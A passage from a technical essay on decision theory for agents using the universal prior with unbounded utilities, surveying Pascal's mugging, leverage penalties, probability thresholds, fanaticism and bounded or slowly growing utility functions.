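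| Large, with a powerful agent | 110 bits | 2³⁰⁰ | 2²⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2⁻⁴¹⁰ | 2⁻³⁶⁰ |

Ordinary evidence can overcome the penalty if the numbers are moderate. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth. The prior probability of being in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around a room.

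When the numbers are much larger, no evidence can make a hypothesis credible. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, the mugger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) of lives and opens a fiery portal in the sky as proof, but the victim still refuses to believe the offer. To make it credible, the evidence would have to be about a googolplex times more likely if the offer were genuine than if it were fake. No experience could be that strong, because the chance that the victim's neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

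The same reasoning can lead an agent to reject well-supported physics. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could affect those lives by causing or preventing human extinction, so a colleague with a leverage penalty concludes that the equations must be wrong. The colleague would consider a rival theory with an added rule that prevents such large computations vastly more probable, even if the rule made the theory a thousand bits longer.

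The agent may still act sensibly. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/N to the mugger's offer to save N people being genuine, and then sees a portal that is a billion times more likely to appear if the offer is genuine. The probability rises to about a billion divided by N, so the expected value of paying is about a billion lives. The amount the agent is willing to pay therefore depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names.

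Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, because the agent hands over the money while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. He would prefer an agent that reacted to the portal by reconsidering its prior. He admits that this is not ordinary Bayesian updating and that he has not fully specified how it would work.

The leverage penalty alone does not make expected utility converge. A 1/N probability of saving N lives has an expected value of one life, and there are infinitely many possible values of N. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for program length. If an ℓ-bit program describes a world in which the agent can affect N people, the program's weight is about 2^(−ℓ)/N. Each such program then adds at most about 2^(−ℓ) to the difference in expected utility between two options, so the sum over all programs is finite.

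Applied this way, the penalty does not affect hypotheses about huge populations that the agent cannot influence, so the expected utility of each option may still be infinite. It also means that a bystander, who has no leverage, may believe the mugger, but the victim must not, even though both see the same evidence.

Yudkowsky also describes a model that divides the weight of each world among all its parts. In a world of N people, each person's position gets about 1/N of that world's weight. This would remove the difference between victim and bystander, and it would make expected utility converge as long as few people in each world share the agent's evidence.

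If expected utility converges in this model, the model must violate de Blanc's assumption of a computable lower bound. Every finite computable world still has a positive probability, and the number of lives has no upper limit. But the penalty depends on N, and finding N may require running a program that never stops. Although Yudkowsky knew of no better prior, he called his proposal weak and the problem wide open.

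### Priors that fall faster than any computable function

A prior can also directly violate the assumption of a computable lower bound. As in de Blanc's proof, the programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and B(n) is the largest output from those of the first n programs that stop. The prior gives program n a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ/B(n), with B(n) counted as 1 if it would otherwise be zero. If an output's utility equals its size, program n adds at most an amount proportional to 2⁻ⁿ to the expected utility, so the sum converges. Every computable hypothesis keeps a positive probability, but no program can compute a positive lower bound on all these probabilities, because B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

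Utilities that grow faster can still make expected utility diverge. If an output y has utility 2^y, a program with output B(n) has utility 2^(B(n)), and dividing by B(n) is not nearly enough to compensate. A prior that works for every computable utility function has to fall faster, for example by using the busy beaver function for programs with a halting oracle.

Such priors favour short programs so strongly that they make many longer theories almost impossible to learn. Under M, a theory whose program is 100 bits longer than a rival's needs about 100 bits of evidence to become as probable. Under the new prior, all programs after the first one that outputs 3↑↑↑3 have weights below 1/3↑↑↑3. A theory after that point can become more probable than one well before it only if an observation contradicts the earlier theory outright, or if the agent gathers more evidence than any brain could hold.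 The prior penalises a long theory about rust as heavily as an equally long one about magic powers. In practice, it works much like a cutoff at the length of the first program that outputs 3↑↑↑3.

### Approximations that never agree

The speed prior is computable, and so is a cut prior that keeps a finite set of computable laws. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a problem with using computable priors in place of M. When critics object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that all versions of M come to agree in the long run. They answer the objection that nobody can compute M by proposing computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

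Each version of M dominates the others, so they agree in the long run and assign probability zero to the same events. Computable approximations are not guaranteed to do either. Putnam's construction shows that each approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence may differ from one approximation to another.

For example, suppose one prior divides its probability equally between "all zeros" and a fair coin, while another contains only the fair coin. After 20 zeros, the first prior gives a probability of about 0.999999 to the claim that the zeros will continue forever. The second gives this claim probability zero and still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit is zero. Further zeros move the first prior's probability closer to 1 and leave the second's at zero. Before any data arrived, the first prior gave a probability of 1/2 to the all-zeros sequence,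 which produces this disagreement.

Neth generalizes this point with a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under another, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence that drives the two towards maximal disagreement. The choice of universal machine or approximation method can create such a difference. Cutting the priors at different program lengths can too, so two agents who do this may never agree, even if they see the same data forever.

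We could avoid this by requiring all approximations to assign probability zero to the same sequences. They would then all exclude some computable sequences in advance, which is a substantive assumption about the world. Neth points out that Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions by covering every computable pattern.

One might instead keep M as one's real prior and use the approximations to estimate its probabilities. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if someone could adopt M, but he doubts that a physical agent can represent and act on a prior it cannot compute. He adds that the dilemma is a problem for those who claim that Solomonoff's prior is universal or objective, but creates no new difficulty for subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as a personal starting point.

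## Ignoring small probabilities when choosing

Agents that cut their priors at different lengths may never come to agree, and they can never learn that a hypothesis they removed is true. An agent avoids both problems if it keeps all its probabilities and ignores the small ones only when it compares options. It forms its beliefs using M as usual, and uses a threshold rule to determine which of them affect its choices.

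Suppose the threshold t is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and a hypothesis has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so the agent ignores it at first. If the hypothesis then correctly predicts every bit with certainty while its main rival is a fair coin, each bit doubles its odds. After 11 bits it passes the threshold and the agent starts to consider it in decisions. After 50 bits it is about a thousand times more probable than the coin.

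There are separate reasons not to remove improbable hypotheses from one's beliefs. People who apply Bayes's theorem to the history of science sometimes leave out very implausible theories, assuming that this makes no difference. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, argue that leaving them out can seriously distort the results.

### Proposed thresholds

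Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the St Petersburg problem, suggested solving it by ignoring cases with a very small probability, however much they add to the expectation (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about this difference.

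Nicholas Smith revived the idea in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) to get a sensible value for the Pasadena game, whose expected utility depends on the order in which one adds the terms. He holds that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they should, and put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

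Both games have a finite value under any of these thresholds. A game lasts exactly n tosses with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so an agent with a threshold ignores every game longer than a certain number of tosses.

| Threshold | Longest game that counts | Value of the St Petersburg game | Value of the Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 13 tosses | 13 | 0.73 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 17 tosses | 17 | 0.72 |
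| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 tosses | 50 | 0.68 |

The order of the terms no longer matters for the Pasadena game, because the same results pass the threshold in any order.

If an agent ignores hypotheses with probabilities below a threshold t, at most 1/t mutually exclusive hypotheses remain, by the same counting that showed why every prior has zeros. With a threshold of one in a billion, the agent considers at most a billion hypotheses. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and calculates expected utility from a finite number of terms, so the total is finite if each term is. As with a cut prior, a hypothesis that contains a St Petersburg game can still contribute an infinite term, so the agent has to apply the threshold to final results, including the results of chance events, and not just to hypotheses.

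### Why ignore anything?

A common argument for maximising expected utility is that, over many similar gambles, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected utility, so the policy is very likely to do best overall. Kosonen shows that the same reasoning can count against the policy. In her example, Satan visits Earth every fifty years and offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until his next visit. The chance that even one of 20 million tosses lands heads is one in a googolplex, but Satan can promise enough planets to give each toss a positive expected utility. People who maximise expected utility accept every time and almost certainly get a billion years of torture and no happy planets, so refusing is overwhelmingly likely to do best.

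A threshold rule would be easier to justify if the small probabilities made almost no difference to total expected utility. A LessWrong post, *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*, claims that this is true for every utility function, arguing that very improbable worlds are chaotic and their random rewards cancel out. The programs that simulate happy lives are a counterexample, because their payoffs are all positive and so cannot cancel. An agent that ignores these programs leaves out an infinite amount of expected utility, so it cannot defend the rule as a good approximation.

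### How finely to divide the possibilities

Suppose the agent's threshold is 1 in 1,000 and a lottery has 2,000 tickets, each equally likely to win. Each ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning, so the agent ignores every possible result and has no results left to average. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that defenders of threshold rules need a procedure for telling such harmless lotteries from the troublesome ones.

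The problem is worse with programs, because the agent can divide any hypothesis as finely as it likes. For example, it can take a program with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and add instructions to read 20 more bits and do nothing with them. Apart from the small added length of the instructions, this turns one hypothesis into about a million, each with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. With a threshold of 2⁻³⁰, the agent counts the original hypothesis but ignores all the copies. Real differences between worlds have the same effect. If the agent's description of the world includes the results of 31 fair coin tosses, every complete description has a probability below 2⁻³⁰.

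One solution is to treat results with the same utility as a single result. The million copies then count as one result again, and so do the 1,999 losing tickets in an ordinary lottery. But if the 2,000 tickets carry different prizes, from 1 to 2,000 units, every result has a different utility and the agent again ignores them all. Kosonen considers lowering the threshold in such cases until some result passes it. This fails if every result has probability zero, as when a dart lands on a board where each point carries a different prize.

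Two of the rules that Kosonen compares avoid the problem by looking at an option's whole range of payoffs. Tail discounting, which she takes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, orders the payoffs from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the lottery with 2,000 different prizes, it removes the two smallest and the two largest, leaving the average at 1,000.5. Stochastic discounting keeps all the probabilities but caps gains at the highest level the option has at least a probability t of reaching, and limits losses in the same way. In the lottery, it counts the prize of 2,000 as 1,999 and changes nothing else.

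Dividing hypotheses more finely does not change an option's probability of reaching a given utility, so it does not affect either rule. Both rules may keep infinitely many hypotheses, so the counting argument for convergence no longer applies. The expected utility is still finite because every utility that counts lies between two finite limits.

However, these rules can fail to ignore a mugger. If the agent thinks it has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven anyway, a payoff as large as the mugger's is no longer at the extreme end of the range. The same is true if the agent values the total number of happy lives and gives a 1 per cent probability to an enormous universe. Kosonen describes versions that apply the threshold to the changes an option makes compared with doing nothing, so they ignore the mugger's offer whatever else the universe contains. But she notes that such a version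 of stochastic discounting must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some.

### Abnormal possibilities

*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by Martin Smith (not the Smith who wrote about the Pasadena game), proposes using abnormality instead of probability to decide what to ignore. On this view, people may ignore a possibility if it would be very abnormal, meaning that, given the evidence, it would need far more explanation than its absence. In Smith's example, a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so it carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, derailing urgent negotiations and causing a nuclear war. Expected utility theory could make the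 choice depend on this risk instead of on prices and distances. Smith's theory allows the shopper either to ignore the risk or to take it into account.

Statistical evidence alone does not make a possibility abnormal. If builders know only that their materials release little radioactive radon gas on average, a high level in one batch would need no special explanation, so they should consider that possibility. If tests have cleared the batch, a high level would need explaining, and they may be able to ignore the possibility.

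This seems to solve the lottery problem, since a win for one ticket needs no more explanation than a win for any other. But it may not help with the St Petersburg game. A run of 60 tails is as probable as any other sequence of 60 tosses, and if it needs no special explanation either, the agent must count every prize and the game's value is infinite again. M also provides no measure of abnormality, so the agent would need to get one from somewhere else.

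### Preferring the worse option

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The simplest threshold rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and maximises expected utility over the rest. An agent that follows this rule is indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million units, even though the ticket dominates.

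One repair is to break ties by comparing full expected utilities, which Martin Smith offers as one of two possible replies for his own theory. The other is to accept the indifference, since someone who is allowed to ignore a possibility may also treat options that differ only in that possibility as equivalent. Comparing full expected utilities may not work for an agent that uses M and has unbounded utilities, because they are often infinite or undefined. Such an agent would have to check for dominance directly.

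Breaking ties is also not enough in general, as Kosonen shows with the following options and a threshold of 0.03.

| State | Probability | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

B dominates A because it pays 90 more in state 2 and the same everywhere else. The chance of getting 100 is 0.01 with A and 0.02 with B, so the agent ignores that prize in both cases. After rescaling, A is worth 0.5 × 10/0.99, or about 5.05, and B is worth 0.49 × 10/0.98, or exactly 5. The agent chooses A because its rescaled value is strictly higher, so a tie-breaking rule would not apply.

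Ignoring improbable states instead of improbable results fixes this example but can produce circular preferences. Suppose a machine picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 0.02. Option A pays 1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays 10. Option C pays 1,000 if the number is 1 and pays 1 otherwise. When the agent compares two options, it groups the numbers that give the same pair of payoffs.

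| Comparison | What the agent ignores | Values | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nothing, because 1 and 2 form one state with probability 0.02 | 20 and 10 | A |
| B and C | the number 1 | 10 and 1 | B |
| C and A | the numbers 1 and 2, which are now separate states | 1 and 0 | C |

If the agent instead divides the states by looking at all three options together, it ignores both 1 and 2 and chooses B. It then prefers A to B when those are the only options, but B to A when C is also available.

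Tail and stochastic discounting avoid these particular failures. In the four-state example, both rules give A and B a value of about 5.1, and the agent then chooses B because B has the higher full expected utility.

Defenders of simpler rules can add dominance as a separate requirement, as Monton proposes. An agent would first discard dominated options and then apply the threshold to the rest. Kosonen says this looks ad hoc, though some may accept that for a better fit with intuition. Monton also points out that expected utility theory can itself conflict with dominance, because it ignores what happens in possible states with probability zero. An agent that uses M has this problem with uncomputable hypotheses, as in the earlier example of a bet that can only lose.

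Some problems remain even if no option dominates another. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A patient using Buffon's threshold would ignore both a 1 in 11,000 risk of dying in one operation and a 1 in 11 million risk in another, and would choose the more dangerous operation if it cost a penny less.

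### Paying for nothing

Tail and stochastic discounting have a different weakness, which Kosonen illustrates with a sequence of choices. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent. Option A gives nothing, and option B gives an even chance of winning 1 unit or losing a million units. Any sensible agent prefers A. Now suppose the agent has a 98 per cent chance of receiving 1 unit, and gets A or B only in the remaining 2 per cent.

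| Plan | Chance of gaining 1 | Chance of gaining nothing | Chance of losing a million | Value with stochastic discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A if the choice arises | 98% | 2% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Take B if the choice arises | 99% | 0 | 1% | 0.99 |

The chance of losing a million is now below the threshold, so the agent prefers the plan that includes B. It would still prefer this plan if the possible loss were a trillion.

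A trader can profit from this. The agent starts with the plan that includes B, and the trader offers to exchange it for a plan that pays 0.01 units less in every case. If the agent refuses and the 2 per cent event occurs, the trader will let it exchange B for A. The agent knows it would accept that later exchange, so it treats refusing the first offer as choosing the plan with A, which is worth 0.98. The plan with the fee is worth 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the agent pays the fee. It could have kept the original plan for free by refusing both offers.

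An agent could avoid the loss by planning to refuse the trader's first offer and keep B if the 2 per cent event occurred, then sticking to that plan. Kosonen considers this unreasonable, because the agent would be choosing an even chance of losing a million when it could be certain of losing nothing. She adds that even without a trader, the agent would, if it could, commit itself to B before learning whether the event had occurred, and so turn down free information. But she acknowledges the reply that anyone who calls this commitment irrational is assuming that the agent's original preference was irrational.

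These examples count against threshold rules, but they do not show that an agent with unbounded utilities should consider every probability, however small. Kosonen cites work by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs suggesting that such agents are vulnerable to sure losses even if they do. To protect itself completely, an agent would also have to change its utilities.

### Small risks that add up

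Buffon's threshold, 1 in 10,000, is the risk of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day. Over a year, a daily risk of that size adds up to about 3.6 per cent, which few people would ignore. Someone who accepts a risk just below the threshold often enough will therefore almost certainly suffer the harm eventually.

Isaacs criticised threshold rules in 2016 with a problem about sequences of choices. According to Kosonen, Nicholas Smith and Monton both answered that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. A person deciding whether to run a risk every day would then consider the total risk for the year, which is above the threshold. This is sensible advice, but the rule no longer settles the matter by itself, because someone has to decide which choices are similar enough to count together. (It also does not help against the trader, whose two offers are not similar choices.)

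The problem is harder when different people make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3 per cent. But if every operator uses Buffon's threshold and firing has a small downside, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

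The operators could avoid this by asking whether they have a good chance as a group. Each operator's decision would then depend on how many other systems exist, even distant ones the operator cannot influence. An operator with the only system should do nothing, while one among 100,000 should fire. This violates separability, the principle that what a person ought to do should not depend on choices other people face elsewhere that the person cannot influence.

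### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Monton accepts that no single threshold is correct and thinks each person can choose one within reason. That may be acceptable for private choices, but Kosonen finds it less acceptable in ethics, where people want to know which option is actually better.

No threshold removes all the conclusions the rule was supposed to avoid. With a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a person with unbounded utilities should still give up any sure benefit for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough one. This hardly seems more reasonable than doing the same for a slightly smaller chance. Kosonen says a vague threshold might reduce the problem somewhat.

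The threshold also makes a learning agent's decisions change abruptly. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 in a billion to the claim that some action would save 10²⁰ lives. The agent ignores the claim. If a small piece of evidence then doubles the claim's odds, the action's expected benefit rises from zero to about 180 billion lives. A mugger who produces enough evidence to pass the threshold can get anything by naming a large enough number. Under the leverage penalty, by contrast, the amount the agent would pay depends on the strength of the evidence.

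A small change in the threshold, or a different universal machine, can also reverse a choice, just as it can with a cut prior.

### The price of never ignoring anything

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, however good a sure benefit is, a tiny probability of some sufficiently large benefit is better. Few people find this attractive, but Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three unpalatable properties. It may be reckless, their term for fanatical. It may be timid, meaning that it permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

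A series of small steps shows why. The series starts with a sure benefit of 100 happy lives. Each step reduces the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by a million. Every step looks like an improvement, since it offers a much greater benefit for a tiny increase in risk. After 20,713 steps, the probability is below one in a billion. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point, then the final gamble is better than the sure benefit. More steps can make the probability as small as we like.

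An agent with a threshold of one in a billion accepts the first 20,712 steps and rejects the next, even if that step would multiply the number of lives by 3↑↑↑3 instead of a million. So the rule is timid at that step, and just before it the rule recommends giving up 100 certain lives for odds of one in a billion. Rules that compare options in pairs can avoid the sudden stop by allowing circular preferences, which is the third unpalatable property. Cibinel argues that precise versions of threshold rules lead to either circular preferences or fanatical verdicts, and that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help. Beckstead and Thomas extend their problem to bad outcomes, where a reckless agent would accept any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large disaster.

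As Kosonen reports, Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by showing that anyone who rejects it must violate either separability or stochastic dominance. The version of stochastic discounting based on total utility violates separability. If an altruist who follows it learns that the past was much better than people had thought, the total value of the world may stay positive even after some improbable disaster. The altruist may then have to count a risk of disaster that the rule previously let them ignore, even though the risk hasn't changed.

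Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. He finds that separability and stochastic dominance are inconsistent, so fanatics cannot satisfy both principles either, which weakens Wilkinson's argument considerably. Kosonen notes, however, that the inconsistency appears when nearby and distant events are correlated, whereas threshold rules violate separability even when those events are independent, as in the asteroid example.

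Whether fanaticism is acceptable remains disputed. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, accepts that anti-fanaticism is very intuitive but argues that the intuitions behind it can't be maintained in full generality. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive and that common sense requires something more moderate.

Fanaticism is also an incomplete guide for an agent that uses M with computable, unbounded utilities. It covers comparisons between a sure benefit and a small chance of a larger finite one, but this agent's options have infinite or undefined expected utilities, so the agent needs another way to compare them.

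## Changing the utility function or the way options are compared

An agent can keep the universal prior M, count every probability however small, and still get a finite expected utility for every option if its utility function is bounded. It could also use a utility function that grows without limit but extremely slowly, or compare options without calculating an expected utility for each. In every case, it has to decide what utility to assign to M's missing probability.

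### Bounded utility

A utility function is bounded if there is some number b such that every outcome has a utility between −b and b. Expected utility then converges under any prior. The size of each term is at most b times the probability of the hypothesis, and the probabilities add up to at most 1, so

$$\sum_i P(h_i\mid x)\,|u(a,h_i)|\;\le\; b\sum_i P(h_i\mid x)\;\le\; b$$

The running total of the positive terms never falls and never exceeds b, so it approaches a limit. The running total of the sizes of the negative terms approaches a limit for the same reason. The expected utility is the first limit minus the second, and neither limit depends on the order of the terms. Leaving out hypotheses with a combined probability of δ changes the expected utility by at most δb, so a calculation that covers most of the probability is a good approximation.

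Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1,000. A hypothesis with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ then adds at most 1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 0.9 billionths of a unit, to an option's expected utility. If giving five dollars to Pascal's mugger lowers utility by 0.001 units, this hypothesis cannot justify paying, whatever number the mugger names. Paying makes sense only if it raises the chance of a better outcome by at least one in a million.

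This resembles a threshold, except that it depends on the cost and the agent never discards a probability. Splitting a hypothesis into a million copies makes no difference, because the copies' contributions add up to the original's. Small everyday risks also add up correctly.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant argued that an agent's designers can simply choose a bounded utility function, which would essentially prevent Pascal's mugging. Another replied that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are wide enough. If the upper limit were 10¹⁵ instead of 1,000, the same 2⁻⁴⁰ hypothesis could add about 909 units of expected utility, far more than the cost of paying. Utility has no natural unit, so whether the mugging works depends on how far the limit is above everyday stakes.

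*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that suggests a way to find that limit. If utilities had no upper limit, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for a gamble that otherwise ends in a far worse result. Someone who would refuse every such gamble when the chance of winning is below 1 in 1,000 therefore has a limit. If the worse result has utility 0 and the long and happy life has utility 1, no prize can have a utility above 1,000.

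*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out that the argument does not rule out infinite utilities, because a long and happy life could have an infinite utility that nothing exceeds. A person with these utilities would give up any finite benefit for the slightest real increase in the chance of such a life, which also seems too extreme.

A bounded function has to flatten out as outcomes improve. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is 1,000 × n/(n + 1 billion).

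| Happy lives | Utility | Utility of one more life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | 500 | 0.00000025 |
| 1 trillion | 999.001 | 0.000000000001 |

An agent with this function in a world of a trillion happy lives would refuse any gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them all, no matter how many lives it would otherwise add, because the gamble's expected utility is below 999. This is the timid option in Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma.

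The function also conflicts with the view that every life matters equally, because one more life in a world of a trillion counts about a millionth as much as the first. If an agent that knew of 8 billion happy lives discovered another trillion in a distant galaxy, it would value saving someone on Earth about 12,500 times less. The function therefore violates separability, as some threshold rules do.

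Defenders can reply that a utility function describes which gambles to accept, not how good each outcome is. The function above always rises with the number of lives, so the agent prefers more lives to fewer whenever no risk is involved. The agent could hold that each life adds the same value and still be cautious about risking lives, but then it no longer maximises the expected number of lives. For example, it prefers a certain billion lives, worth 500 units, to an even chance of 3 billion or none, worth 375, although the gamble produces 1.5 billion on average.

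Another possibility is to apply the bounded function only to the lives the agent's own action adds. The value of an action then doesn't depend on what happens in distant galaxies, but the total depends on how the agent divides its actions. Saving 1 billion lives in each of two actions would count as 500 + 500 = 1,000 units, while saving 2 billion in one action would count as 667.

AIXI avoids divergence because its utilities are bounded. With rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, no history is worth more than 1 unit. Discounting alone would not prevent divergence, because without the limit on each reward, a happy-life program could deliver m↑↑↑m units at the next step, where the discount factor is still 1/2.

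Bounding the utility function gives every option a finite value, but there may still be no best option. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once, where pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. Pressing at step 2 gives 1/2 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is best. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which this one is not.

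### Utility that grows very slowly

De Blanc's 2007 theorem assumes that a program can calculate an unbounded lower bound on the size of the utilities. An unbounded utility function has no such lower bound if it grows slowly enough. For example, let BB(k) be the busy beaver function for programs of at most k bits, and let the utility of N happy lives be the smallest k for which BB(k) is at least N. This inverse of the busy beaver function equals the length of the shortest program that prints N or a larger number.

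This function has no upper limit, because no fixed program length is enough for every number. Suppose a program could calculate an unbounded lower bound g on this function. Given k, another program could search for a number N with g(N) greater than k. The utility of N would also be greater than k, so N would be larger than BB(k). But specifying k takes only about 2 log₂ k bits, so for large k this search program is shorter than k bits and cannot print a number larger than BB(k). Therefore, no such g exists, and de Blanc's theorem does not apply.

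To show that the expected utility is finite, we also need the probability of very large numbers. In *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, Andreev (2017) considers the universal probability of each whole number, which is roughly the chance that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints the number and stops. His results imply that the numbers above BB(k) have a combined probability of at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, and at least about 2⁻ᵏ/k².

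The proof of the upper limit uses a program that approximates these probabilities from below and outputs a series of numbers. Whenever the numbers above its last output have accumulated a probability of more than 2⁻ᵏ, the program outputs a new number larger than any it has found so far. This happens fewer than 2ᵏ times, because each time uses up more than 2⁻ᵏ of a total probability of at most 1. The last output can therefore be computed from a k-bit count of these times, so it is at most BB(k + c) for some constant c. The numbers above it have a combined probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ.

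The expected value of a whole-number utility is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the utility exceeds k. The utility exceeds k exactly when N is larger than BB(k), so

$$E[u]=\sum_{k\ge 0}P\big(N>BB(k)\big)\;\le\; c'\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right)=2c'$$

for some constant c′. The expected utility is finite. It would remain finite if the probabilities were larger by a factor that is polynomial in k. With a factor of k², for example, the sum of k²/2ᵏ is 6. The same holds under M if the data spell out N, because M's probability for this is at most a constant times the universal probability of N. Evidence x raises it by a factor of at most 1/M(x), which is also finite.

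This works only if a program calculates the payoff and then stops. A world that runs forever can reach BB(k) lives with a much shorter program, which runs all programs of up to k bits in parallel. Whenever one of them stops after printing a number larger than the count of lives so far, the world creates more lives until the count matches. The count eventually reaches BB(k) and stays there, although the program can't detect when this happens. The program needs only about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant, so its weight is proportional to 1/k², while the utility is about k. Summed over k, these worlds contribute a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An agent that counts lives over endless histories would need an even slower-growing utility function, such as the inverse of the busy beaver function for programs with a halting oracle, and would have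 to assign a finite utility to worlds with infinitely many lives.

Avoiding de Blanc's assumption also does not guarantee a finite expected utility. If the utility were 3ᵏ instead of k, it would still have no computable unbounded lower bound, because the logarithm of one would be such a bound for k. But 3ᵏ grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the expected utility would be infinite.

In practice, an agent with the inverse busy beaver function as its utility function would be indifferent to almost everything. We can see this from the first five busy beaver values, which are known if we measure program size by the number of states in a Turing machine.

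| Happy lives | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 13 | 4 |
| 14 to 4,098 | 5 |
| 4,099 to BB(6) | 6 |

BB(6) is unknown, but it is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent would therefore see no loss if a population of 8 billion happy people fell to 5,000. The function could rise slightly within each step, but each person would still add almost no utility.

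No program can calculate this function in general. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) shows that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the value of the step-counting version of the busy beaver function for machines with 7,910 states. Later work has lowered that number. Replacing the function with a computable one brings the divergence back, however slowly the replacement grows.

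For any payoff that people could describe, a utility function that grows very slowly behaves much like a bounded one. A short program prints 3↑↑↑3, so 3↑↑↑3 lives might be worth only a few hundred units. An agent that finds this indifference unacceptable gains little by choosing very slow growth over a bound.

### Comparing options by their differences

An agent that wants to keep its unbounded utilities can subtract one option from another under each hypothesis before adding anything up:

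$$D(a,b)=\sum_i P(h_i\mid x)\,\big[u(a,h_i)-u(b,h_i)\big]$$

Option a ranks higher if the result is positive. The St Petersburg game and a version that adds one unit to every prize both have infinite expected utility, but this rule ranks the second game higher because the difference is 1 in every case.

The method can also cancel out the happy-life programs. Suppose option A saves five people and option B saves three under ordinary hypotheses with a combined probability of 0.99. Under the remaining hypotheses, vast numbers of happy people exist and the agent's choice makes no difference. Both options have infinite expected utility, but A is better by 2 × 0.99, or 1.98 units. In general, if the agent's choice never changes the utility by more than some fixed amount, the sum of the differences converges by the same proof as for bounded utility.

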